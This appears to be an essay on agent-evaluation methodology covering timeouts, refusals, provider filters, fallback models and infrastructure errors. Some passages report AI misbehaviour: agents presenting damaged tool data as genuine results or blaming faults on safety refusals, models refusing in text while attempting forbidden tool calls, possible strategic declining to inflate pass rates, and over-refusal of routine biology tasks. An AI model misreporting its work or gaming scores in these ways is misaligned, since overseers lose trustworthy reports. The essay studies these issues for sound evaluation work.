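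A time limit on each command or model request keeps one that hangs from using up the whole run. UK AISI's example allows 15 minutes for the run and 3 minutes for each shell command. The protection is weak if the two limits are too close together. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, allows 300 seconds per task and 120 seconds per model request, with up to five retries, so two requests that hang use up 240 of the 300 seconds. It also has two separate 300-second limits. One kills the container and gives a score of zero, while the other ends the agent's loop, and the partial work is graded.

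*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) records grader timeouts separately from agent timeouts. On Terminal-Bench 1.1, the tests for the same five tasks timed out with both harnesses at every reasoning setting, and did so again when one set of solutions was rerun with one-hour limits. The paper keeps these tasks in the denominator, which lowers both harnesses' scores equally. By contrast, the agent in the paper's new harness timed out once at low reasoning effort, once at medium and three times at high.

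Token and step limits don't depend on the provider's speed, but they can favour different agents from those that time limits favour. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on reasoning tasks. On competition mathematics, the model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens in the OpenCode harness than when it answered directly without tools, but took 49.6% longer. A tight token limit would therefore favour OpenCode, while a tight time limit would favour direct answers. Server load varied between runs, so the time difference isn't entirely due to the harness.

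A step limit favours agents that do more per step. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, found that OpenAI's Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro both solved 65.1% of a set of strategy tasks, but averaged 26.2 and 62.4 tool calls respectively. A limit of 40 calls would have cut off Kimi far more often than Astra. "Step" also has no fixed meaning. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of how agents cope with broken tools, limits its agents to 40 rounds, 40 turns or 25 "supersteps", depending on the framework they run in.

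### "Solved within 15 minutes"

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. It finishes correctly after 4, 6, 9 and 13 minutes, and with a wrong answer after 7 and 11. The harness stops the other four runs at 15 minutes. The score of 40% means that the agent solves this task within 15 minutes in four runs out of ten, so reporting the score without the time limit is incomplete.

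The four timeouts show that success had not come by minute 15. They do not show that it never would. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. If T is the time at which a run succeeds, and T is infinite for a run that never does, then the score at a limit of t minutes is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

If a run succeeds within the limit, its T is known, but if it times out, all that is known is that T is greater than the limit. A run that ends in a wrong answer is not censored, because the agent has already stopped and more time would not change the result.

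The evaluator can therefore compute the score for any shorter limit from the same ten runs. With a 10-minute limit, the agent succeeds in three runs, or 30%, and with a 5-minute limit, it succeeds in one, or 10%. For longer limits, the evaluator can only bound the score. With a 30-minute limit, it would be between 40%, if none of the four stopped runs succeeded, and 80%, if all of them did.

*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that find bugs in code, uses stored runs in this way to give scores at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes for seven models and three harnesses. Its clock counts model responses and tool use but excludes recorded time spent waiting for the API or for computing power. The method assumes that an agent would have acted the same way under the shorter limit. This may be false if the agent knows the limit and can hurry, in which case the evaluator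 needs new runs at each limit.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator can combine runs that stop at different times, for example because a server failed partway through some of them. At each moment, it divides the number of events by the number of runs still under observation, so a run that stopped at minute 5 counts only for the first five minutes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that reach step 20 without a claim as censored. If the event is success, an evaluator who enters wrong answers as censored assumes that those runs could still have succeeded, which makes the estimate too high.

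Running agents without any limit avoids censoring. *AgentTime* (2026) removes the time limits from 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, lets the agent end each run itself, and records how long the run takes. This is impractical for most evaluators to do for every agent, because a stuck agent can keep running with no realistic chance of success.

### Four ways to count a timeout

If one of the four stopped runs in the example had already produced work that passes the tests, the score would depend on the rule, because each rule measures something different.

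| Rule | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the state the agent left | How often is the work right when time is up? | 50% |
| Count as failure | How often does the agent finish correctly in time? | 40% |
| Exclude | When the agent finishes in time, how often is it right? | 67% |
| Retry until a run finishes | How often is the first finished run right, however many attempts it takes? | 67% on average |

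**Grading the state** left at the timeout suits work that a user could pick up and use. Terminal-Bench does this. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. At that rate, an agent that times out in 30% of its runs would score about 3.5 percentage points higher than if every timeout counted as a failure.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) grades whatever files exist after five hours. Only 3.8% of runs reached that limit, and their mean score was 20.7 out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. These figures give an overall mean of about 32.7. It would be 31.9 if timeouts scored zero and 33.2 if the evaluators excluded them, so with few timeouts, the choice of rule changes the mean by less than a point. Timeouts were about twice as common in the hardest group of tasks as in the other two, but difficulty does not explain the whole gap in scores, because timed-out runs also scored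 lower within each group.

A run that times out may also have other problems. The labelling instructions in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent tasks from many benchmarks, allow a run to be labelled both "agent timeout" and, for example, "wrong factual answer" if the partial work already contains a clear mistake. Grading the state the run left behind gives evaluators the information to apply both labels.

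**Counting a timeout as a failure** is stricter. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, marks a run that exceeds its limit as a timeout even if a submission file exists. An agent that finishes a good solution early but keeps working on it past the limit gets no credit. That is reasonable if knowing when to stop is part of the task, but it can leave finished work out of the score. The rule is simple to apply and keeps every planned run in the denominator.

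Scoring a timeout as a failure is fair only if the agents have the same time limit. Anthropic says that agents with different time limits "aren't taking the same test." *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents, gives a timed-out run zero and does not repeat it, but the limit is 1,200 seconds for one of its harnesses, Agent-Zero, and 300 for the others. This does not affect its comparison of each agent with and without memory, because both versions have the same limit, but it makes comparisons between harnesses less reliable. *MathlibPR* (2026), which asks models to judge proposed changes to a mathematics library, gave Codex 900 seconds per item but limited Claude Code to 300 to save computing costs.

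**Excluding timeouts** introduces the bias described earlier, which arises whenever the chance of losing a run depends on its outcome. A table can also exclude timeouts from some columns and not others. *CheckerBench* counts unfinished runs as unsuccessful in its pass rate, but two of its quality scores average only the runs that finished, so with a 10-minute limit those scores cover only the agent's quickest runs.

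The pilot study of *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on hardware design, keeps a timed-out run if it leaves work that the grader can score. If the study excludes the other timed-out runs, only the better ones remain, so a mixed rule like this needs particular care. The researchers describe their pilot as diagnostic and do not rank the models.

### Retrying until a run finishes

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the last of the four rules. Its agents work in two turns of 3,000 seconds each, and if either turn is interrupted, the researchers discard the attempt and start again. An attempt that finishes without usable output scores zero, because they consider missing output a failure at the task and an interrupted attempt an incomplete execution.

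That reasoning works for a lost connection. It works less well for an agent that spends 50 minutes going in circles, because the repeat gives it another chance that an agent with a prompt wrong answer never gets. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and u the chance that it times out. If attempts are independent, the first finished run succeeds with probability

p / (1 − u)

and the agent needs 1 / (1 − u) attempts on average. Suppose agent C always finishes in time and succeeds in half of its attempts. Agent D succeeds in 40%, gives a wrong answer in 20% and runs out of time in 40%. C scores 50%. D scores 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, although a user who gave each agent one attempt would do better with C. At 50 minutes per timeout, D would also have spent an average of 33 minutes per task on attempts that do not appear in the results.

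On a single task, retrying until an attempt finishes gives the same score on average as excluding the unfinished attempts. Over a whole benchmark, retrying is somewhat better because every task keeps its full weight, while exclusion leaves fewer attempts on the tasks where the agent is slow. Retrying still biases the score within each task, because the discarded attempts are mostly bad ones. The rule also needs a maximum number of attempts, since an agent that never finishes a task would otherwise repeat it forever.

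The rule probably had little effect on the top of the published EverydayBench ranking. The two leading agents, both with a pass rate of 54.55%, averaged about seven and eight minutes per task, so they can rarely have come near the limit. Qwen Code with Qwen3.7-Plus is the agent most likely to have benefited from retries, because it averaged over 13 minutes with a standard deviation of 29, which indicates a few very long runs. It still came last, with 9.09%. The number of discarded attempts for each agent would show how much the rule helped.

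Liu and colleagues chose the opposite policy for their benchmark of 191 tool-use tasks. They record timeouts separately from infrastructure faults, divide the total score by the planned number of tasks, and do not replace failed runs with higher-scoring reruns. An evaluator who likes the retry rule for outages can combine the two approaches by repeating runs interrupted by infrastructure faults and keeping those in which the agent ran out of time.

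### What Terminal-Bench agents did with more time

However a timeout is counted, it doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with more time. Buchanan and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark. Task contributors had originally set the time limits based on their own resource use.

At the standard limits, over half of the failed runs ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, but this is not a fair comparison of the harnesses because each ran with a different set of models. Timeouts were especially common for the weakest agents, such as the baseline harness Terminus-2 with Qwen 3.5 9B or GPT-5.4 mini.

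The researchers then extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they finished. Because of the cost, only some of the agents took part. The most informative comparison holds the model fixed and changes the harness:

| Model | Codex's lead over Terminus-2, standard limits | Lead with limits extended 32 times |
|---|---|---|
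| GPT-5.4 | About 20 points | Mostly gone |
| GPT-5.4 mini | About 30 points | About 5 points |

Codex's lead over Terminus-2 at the standard limits was mainly one of speed. In the longer runs, GPT-5.4 mostly reached the same solutions with Terminus-2, but later. The speed is a real advantage for anyone who has to wait for the result, but a reader who saw only the scores at the standard limits would conclude that GPT-5.4 can solve many tasks with Codex that it cannot solve with Terminus-2.

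More time helped some agents more than others. Few runs timed out at the largest limit, except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models. Yet the results of the smaller open models, including Gemma 4 31B, levelled off well below those of the strongest agents. Shorter limits had stopped these models from finishing some tasks they could solve, but most of the tasks they still failed were beyond them in the configurations tested. This could not have been inferred from the timeout share at the standard limit, which counts both runs that needed another five minutes and runs that would never have succeeded.

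The experiment does not isolate ability completely, because an agent with eight hours can try more approaches and use more tokens as well as finish its first approach. For example, *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks for other models. With 45 minutes, Kimi K3 scored 0.31, 0.06 and 0.18 on the benchmark's three groups of tasks. With 180 minutes, the lowest-scoring group gained most, and the group that had scored second highest came first. *AutoDataBench* explains that the extra time let the agent test its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not do by reasoning alone.

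In other evaluations the limit barely matters. Zhou and colleagues allowed 9,300 seconds, over two and a half hours, and then rescored the stored runs at 17 lower limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, some shorter limit kept at least 99% of the accuracy, so the original limit was long enough for nearly all of them. The exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.5-27B on a set of science questions, where accuracy was still rising at 9,300 seconds. The ranking of the four systems did not change across the limits that met the 99% standard for all of them. This is unsurprising, because such limits can only reorder systems that have almost equal accuracy.

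### The cost that a generous limit hides

Long limits hide differences in how much time agents need, even though these results seem to favour them. An agent that solves a task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs eight hours, although few users would consider them equally good. Anthropic observes that tight limits reward efficient strategies, while generous ones reward agents that make the most of the resources available. Both are legitimate things to measure, and an evaluator who picks a single limit chooses between them, often without meaning to.

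A report can avoid choosing a single limit by plotting the share of planned runs that had succeeded against the time, tokens or money allowed. A user with ten minutes can then read the success rate at ten minutes. If two curves cross, the faster agent is better under short limits and the slower one under long limits, so no single ranking holds for every budget. Buchanan and colleagues drew similar curves for six agents, using the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds. GLM 5.1 with Claude Code reached a high chance of success on much smaller budgets than the others. GPT-5.4 also reached a high chance but used more tokens.

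Cost figures can also show when extra spending brings no benefit. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol at five levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest to the highest, the pass rate rose from 29.87% to 45.45%, while time per task grew 4.35-fold and cost 5.06-fold. But the step from "high" to "xhigh" raised the cost by 22% while the pass rate fell from 38.96% to 36.36%. That drop is only two of the 77 tasks and may be chance, but it gives no reason to pay more for "xhigh".

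Where there is room for only one number, the resources used per success are a reasonable choice, as long as they include those used in failures and timeouts, which an average over successful runs alone would leave out. Zhou and colleagues found that, with Gemma on a set of difficult exam questions, OpenCode used 0.6% fewer output tokens in total than direct answers but gave 140 correct answers instead of 164, so it used 16.5% more tokens per correct answer.

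An evaluator can draw a full curve from runs at the longest limit, because those runs also supply the scores at every shorter limit. This works directly when runs count only if they finish. If the evaluator instead grades the state the agent leaves when time runs out, they also need copies of the agent's work from the earlier times, since a stored run normally keeps only the final state.

### What to state about limits

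Readers need to know the value of every limit that could have stopped a run, including limits on single commands, model requests and the grader, and how runs that reached a limit were counted. For time limits, they also need to know whether the clock ran during queueing and retries. Any difference in limits between conditions belongs next to the scores, because readers who see two scores side by side will assume the limits were the same.

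The evaluator should also report who set each limit and when. Limits set before the first run, as Zhou and colleagues report for theirs, cannot have been fitted to the results. A later change can be harmless if the evaluator explains it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* discloses that some of its runs without tool faults came from earlier rounds with tighter limits. Those runs finished without reaching the limits, so looser ones would not have extended them. Every run the paper reports as unfinished had the final limits.

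Evaluators should report the timeout rate for each condition, along with the number of planned runs. In the invented evaluation with 200 planned runs per agent, the rate is 15% for agent A (30 runs) and 4% for agent B (8 runs), so the choice of rule matters more for A. If evaluators know whether long work or slow responses caused the timeouts, they should report that beside the rate, as *VEX-Bench* does for the two models with the most timeouts.

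Finally, evaluations should report the score under at least two limits, such as the benchmark's standard time limit and one long enough that few runs reach it. Huang and colleagues did this on 25 tasks, where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% with a 900-second limit and 79.0% with a 3,000-second limit. With so few tasks, some of the 5.5-point difference may be chance, but comparing the scores shows that 900 seconds may have been too short.

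## Refusals

An agent that refuses a task often stops long before it reaches any limit. The refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter run by the provider. The evaluator then has to decide how to count a run that contains little or no attempt at the task.

### Four events that look alike

| Event | What ends the work | What the log usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusal | The model declines in its reply | Ordinary text and a normal stop |
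| Provider block | A filter outside the model | A special stop code, a fixed sentence or an error |
| Refusal partway | The model or the filter, after some work | Tool calls, then a written refusal or a block |
| Empty or cut-off output | A token limit or a technical fault | Little or no usable text |

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, when Claude declines a request, the reply is ordinary text. When a filter intervenes while Claude is writing, the API returns the text so far with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber". This counts as a successful response, so a harness that checks only for errors will miss it.

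When a provider's filter blocks a run, readers also can't tell what the model would have done. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biology tasks and recorded blocks and written refusals separately. On routine research tasks, the provider's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's runs. The model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the runs that the filter let through. Most of GPT-5.5's refusals came from the filter, so they would remain even if OpenAI retrained the model never to decline.

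Refusals partway through a task are common with some models. In *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* (September 2026), the biology data company LatchBio reports on its 10,552 runs of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests a filter on the input. On the other benchmarks, most came after the analysis had begun. Before refusing, the median run in this second group had produced about 1,900 tokens and executed four commands. Such a run costs money and may leave partial work, so the evaluator also needs a rule for whether to grade it.

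Empty or cut-off outputs can look like caution. *ManagerBench* (2025) asks models to choose between two options, A and B. A version of Gemini with a limit on its thinking chose neither in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% for Gemini without the limit. *ManagerBench* attributes the difference to the limit and scores the missing choices as errors. According to Pydantic's *Raise content filter error*, the agent framework Pydantic AI by default raises an error for a filtered response only if the response is empty. It treats any partial text as ordinary output, so a grader may score a cut-off response as the agent's answer.

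An agent could also describe a technical fault as a safety refusal. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested for this by giving agents broken tools and found it in 1 of 396 usable runs under neutral instructions. More often, in 56.6% of runs, the agents presented empty or damaged data as a genuine lack of results.

### How evaluators detect refusals

**Phrase lists** flag a reply as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The human labels gave a refusal rate of 47% (94 responses), while the list gave 28.5% (57 responses). Of the 57 responses the list flagged, 53 were refusals. It missed the other 41 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

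Phrase matching does better when the cases are clearer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched human labels on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a trained classifier model, matched them on 96.3%. Both figures exclude responses that the human readers disagreed on. In agent runs, phrase lists can also produce false positives. If an agent works for an hour and then writes "I was unable to find the file", it has failed rather than refused, but a list that includes "unable to" will flag the response as a refusal.

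Provider metadata is the best evidence of a block, but it doesn't show when a model refuses in its written reply. Its form differs between companies. Wintermute and colleagues look for a stop reason from Anthropic, but for OpenAI and xAI they match a fixed sentence, so their detector will stop working if either company rewords its message.

**Judge models** read the whole response and can recognise indirect refusals. GPT-4o matched the human label on 94.0% of the 200 responses in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. Weaker judges can mistake substantive answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a small Gemma model as its judge, then had three people review 500 of the responses the model had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 contained a substantive answer. Reviewing only labelled refusals finds these errors but not missed refusals, so evaluators should also sample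 the responses that the judge did not label as refusals.

**Human reading** is the standard against which the other methods are judged, although people disagree about borderline cases. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 50 responses and all agreed on 39. Their definition, which is useful for agents, counts a response as a refusal if it declines the central request, but not if it reports that the request is impossible. The agreement rate excludes empty outputs, which they removed before labelling.

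Most evaluators can use metadata for blocks, a judge for everything else, and human readers for a sample of both labels.

### Success as delivered and success given an attempt

Once the evaluator has identified the refusals, there are two reasonable success rates:

success as delivered = successes / planned runs

success given an attempt = successes / (planned runs − refusals)

The rates below are for two invented agents, A and B, with 200 planned runs each. Timeouts and infrastructure errors count as failures in every rate, so only the treatment of refusals changes.

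| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 110 |
| Refusals | 10 | 4 |
| Success as delivered | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Success given an attempt | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Agent B's lead over agent A shrinks from 5 points to 3.5 when refused runs are left out of the success rate instead of being counted as failures. The success rate over all runs equals the rate over non-refused runs multiplied by the share of runs that the agent did not refuse, which is 95% for A and 98% for B.

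Success as delivered is what matters to a user who needs a task done. Success given an attempt measures how well the agent does on the tasks it attempts. This rate also estimates how the agent would score if it never refused, but only when the refused tasks are as difficult as the rest. Had A attempted its ten refused runs, it would have scored between 50% and 55%. Using 52.6% as the estimate assumes that it would have solved about half of them.

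There is little reason to expect refused tasks to be as difficult, on average, as the rest. A filter that blocks specialised work may remove the hardest tasks, while one that reacts to alarming words may remove easy ones. Wintermute and colleagues found that nearly all their configurations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard. The routine tasks often contain words like "pathogen". LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens but never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio considered it difficult to compare the model numerically with the earlier Opus 5, because the samples were small and the attempted tasks differed in difficulty.

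In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to screen biological sequences and found that whether a model answered depended heavily on the class of sequence. They therefore warn that accuracy among the answered items does not measure screening performance. They record refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately, so readers can see how selective the answered set is.

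### Two published rules from July 2026

*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) excludes refusals from its pass rate. The benchmark has 100 data-analysis tasks from disease surveillance, and the researchers ran each task three times with each of 16 combinations of model and harness. They scored every run as correct, incorrect or refused. For each task, they divided the number of correct runs by the total number of correct and incorrect runs, then averaged the results over tasks. A chart beside the pass rates shows all three outcomes as shares of all attempts. Timeouts count as incorrect, because experts using the right methods finish well within the six-hour limit.

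| Provider | Harness | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PI | 27–29% |
| OpenAI | Codex | 8–9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code or PI | 18–31% |
| Google | PI | 7–15% |
| xAI | PI | 0% |

The same OpenAI models refused about three times as often with the PI harness as with Codex.

Excluding refused tasks from the scores affects the top of the ranking. Opus 4.8 with PI and GPT-5.5 with Codex tie at 50.2%, but the Opus score covers only 83 of the 100 tasks. If refusals count as failures, Opus scores at most 41.7%, while GPT-5.5, which refused 8–9% of tasks, scores roughly 46% and leads by at least about four points. Bhasin and colleagues acknowledge that configurations with many refusals are scored on fewer and less comparable tasks. They also warn that a model could raise its pass rate by declining tasks it would probably fail, although they saw no sign of this in the models they tested.

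*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counts refused runs as failures and reports the number of refusals separately. It compares the cost and success of security agents on Cybench, which has 39 offensive exercises, and BOTS v1, which has 31 questions about the records of two security incidents. Each model is scheduled to attempt every exercise and question three times, for a total of 117 planned runs on Cybench and 93 on BOTS v1.

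Their detector flags a turn if the provider reports a content filter, or if the turn contains text, makes no tool call and matches a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. The first refusal detected normally ends the run. The published counts then follow different rules:

- On Cybench, a run counts as refused only if it failed and either its last turn matches the phrase list or its log contains a filter event.
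- On BOTS v1, a match or filter event anywhere in the run is enough, even if the run earned points.

| Model | Cybench refusals | Cybench success | BOTS v1 refusals | BOTS v1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 0.0% | 5 of 93 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 0 of 93 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 0 of 93 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 0 of 93 | 83.7% |
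| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 117 | 94.1% | 0 of 93 | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 76.2% | 2 of 93 | 93.9% |

On Cybench, every refusal is also counted as a failure, so a reader can subtract refusals from the failures. This would be a mistake on BOTS v1, where some runs with refusals count as successes. Fable's 0% on Cybench is accurate as the share of tasks it solved, but, as Kassianik and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure Fable's ability. Fable attempted no tasks, so its success rate on attempted tasks is undefined.

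Counting refusals as failures makes the score depend much less on the detector. If an agent tries a Cybench exercise, gives up and writes that it was unable to finish, the phrase list may misclassify this as a refusal. The success rate stays the same because the run is a failure either way. Under the rule of Bhasin and colleagues, the same mistake would remove a failure from the denominator and raise the score. Detector errors can still affect the security study's results, since a false alarm may end a run that would have recovered.

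*PentestEval* (2025) reruns refused items and does not count the refusals as failures of capability. It found 6 refusals in 648 runs at the two stages where any occurred, so rerunning them could change the success rate at those stages by less than one percentage point. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect so that all models have the same denominator. This suits an exam, where a blank answer earns nothing, but it also counts outputs lost to technical faults as the model's errors.

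Success as delivered works best as a headline with the refusal count beside it, which lets a reader calculate the other rate.

### Testing a version that refuses less

An evaluator can find out how a model would do on refused tasks by testing a version that accepts them. The security study comes close to this, because Kassianik and colleagues reran the three GPT-5.6 models after the account they used passed a verification step at OpenAI around July 20, 2026.

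| Model | Success as delivered, before | Success given an attempt, before | Success as delivered, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 98.7% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 86.9% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

Sol solved the exercise in all 11 runs that it did not refuse, but it scored 87.2% after verification. The 100% score was probably too high an estimate of its ability, though the 9.4% score was much further from the verified result.

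Other things changed besides refusals, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. Luna's later score is lower than its first, even though the first already counted every refusal as a failure, so fewer refusals cannot explain the drop. The three models' scores also fell by 12 to 14 points on BOTS v1, where none of them had refused anything. Kassianik and colleagues describe the results as observational and mention the run date and changes at the provider as possible causes.

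A better test would run the same model with and without its filter, on the same tasks and in the same week. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's technical report, describes one such pair, in which both products are the same model but Fable has added classifiers that block requests. Running both would show how many of the refused tasks the model can solve. It would not replace the score for Fable, since customers with access only to Fable also get the refusals.

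### When another model answers

Some refused requests now go to a substitute. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic can pass it to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, and the run may then contain work by both. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent evaluators handled this:

- Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers, which it recorded on roughly 8% of tasks, and published a blended score.
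- Vals AI published one set of scores with the substitute's answers and another with every refusal as a failure.
- The evaluators behind *Agents' Last Exam* separated tasks that Fable had done alone from those in which Opus took part.

In Vals AI's results, Fable's overall index was 75.14% with the substitute and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the substitute lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The overall index can therefore barely change even when scores drop sharply in the subjects that the filter covers.

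On *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus stepped in. This gap does not measure the difference between the models, because the filter determined which tasks Opus received.

The evaluator may have to look for the substitution. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's Claude Code harness recorded it in a separate log event, not in the answer. UK AISI's framework, Inspect, records which model served each request and counts the substitutions in each run, according to *Fallbacks*. Without a substitute, a refused run in Inspect normally goes on to the grader and scores zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. An optional setting turns refusals into errors, but on its own it stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal. An evaluator who wants a count must also set Inspect to continue after errors.

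Inspect can also repeat a refused request. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that this may work when a request is close to the filter's decision boundary. If the filter blocks such a request half the time, independently on each try, the chance that it blocks the first attempt and all three retries is about 6%. Anthropic's guide warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. Since retries can raise success as delivered, the number allowed is part of the condition, as it is for retries after a provider error.

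The filter can change while the model's name stays the same. In July 2026, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software benchmark APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points lower than at its release in June. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Reports of a filtered model's score therefore need to include the date of the runs.

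### In safety tests, the bias changes sign

Counting crashed runs as failures can make an agent look worse in a test of ability, but counting them as refusals can make it look safer in a test of whether it goes along with harmful requests. Suppose an agent receives 100 such requests, carries out 40, refuses 40 and crashes on 20 before doing anything. Its safety score is 60% if the evaluator counts the crashes as refusals and 50% if the evaluator excludes them. If the harness were repaired and the agent then carried out the remaining 20 requests, the score would be 40%, even though the model had not changed.

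Some safety tests distinguish caution from failure to act. *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, labels runs "Safe Refusal" or "Incapable" and gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when the agent had a clear, safe way to finish. This rule affected 233 of 9,308 runs. Counting those 233 as safe refusals would lower the overall harm rate from 73.8% to 71.8% and leave the ranking of 13 models almost unchanged. *MemRiskBench* (2026) counts refusals as failures by default but publishes a second score that accepts them in the two categories where refusing is the safe outcome.

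In the GAP benchmark, a model can score as safe by doing nothing. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools and harmful requests, and labelled a run safe in its actions if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. A run with no tool calls therefore always counts as safe. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models were safe in only 11% to 24%. Claude's advantage came mostly from not using the tools. That may be genuine caution, so the narrower range is not a fairer score, but an empty reply would receive the same label.

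DeepSeek V3.2's measured safety rose from 21% to 50% when its instructions encouraged tool use. The share of its runs without any tool call also rose, from 7% to 35%, for reasons Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain.

An agent that refuses in words does not necessarily act safely. In their GAP reanalysis, Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses judged safe by their text (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls. They could count these cases without running the models again because the records label the text and the tool calls separately.

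Cartagena and Teixeira had designed their benchmark to measure this mismatch and had already reported it for each model, though Masters and colleagues present the analysis as new. In Cartagena and Teixeira's figures, the rate varies widely around the pooled 20.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given extra safety instructions, attempted a forbidden call in 1.0% of the cases where it refused in its text. GPT-5.2, given instructions that encouraged tool use, did so in 79.3% (211 of 266).

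The text label comes from the final reply, after all the tool calls, so in these cases a model may have retrieved the data before declining to share it. That is less serious than giving the data to the user, but the model still attempted the forbidden action, and a refusal count based on text would not show the attempt.

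## Infrastructure errors and retries

When equipment fails during a run, the evaluator usually runs the task again. That is fair if a server went down, but if the agent caused the crash, the rerun gives it an unfair second attempt. The evaluator also has to notice the crash. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where language models manage companies in a simulated supply chain, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 model calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's failed in the first round. The simulation treated each failed call as an order of zero and logged a rule violation, which made both models look worse at following rules and keeping orders steady. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting separately how often an agent never reached a decision.

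### Deciding whether the agent caused a crash

Some error names show whether the infrastructure or the agent was at fault. For example, a failed login to the model's API is an infrastructure error, while a tool call with missing arguments is usually the agent's error. Marin, an open project for building language models, sorts error names before scoring. Marin's *harbor integration* explains that the project takes its four categories (infrastructure, agent, passthrough and undecided) from a fixed version of Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench. Runs with undecided errors stay ungraded and count against the required completion rate. An error name outside all four categories makes the evaluation fail, so that an update to Harbor cannot change the scoring unnoticed.

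Some errors, such as timeouts, can have several causes. METR's *Runbook* describes a large evaluation in which 73,455 of about 297,000 model calls timed out, while only 37 hit a genuine rate limit. The providers had answered normally, but the machine running the harness was too short of processor time or memory to read the replies. Each timeout triggered a retry, which added to the machine's load. This happened three times, and each time it went unnoticed for about ten hours. METR now looks for timeouts that begin suddenly and affect every model and provider. It also checks the logs of its gateway, the server that passes requests to the providers, which had recorded the "timed-out" requests as complete.

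A useful second check is to run the task's reference solution, its known correct answer, on the same equipment. If that also crashes, the problem is in the environment. Buchanan and colleagues did this when they repaired Terminal-Bench, and they raised limits that were too low to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed.

An infrastructure error can make an agent fail a task even when the reference solution runs cleanly, because the reference solution may use less memory than other valid solutions and does not go through the agent's harness. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, found that Claude Code crashed because Terminal-Bench's containers lacked a standard package of process tools. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that its repairs to the environments, including the fix for the missing package, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

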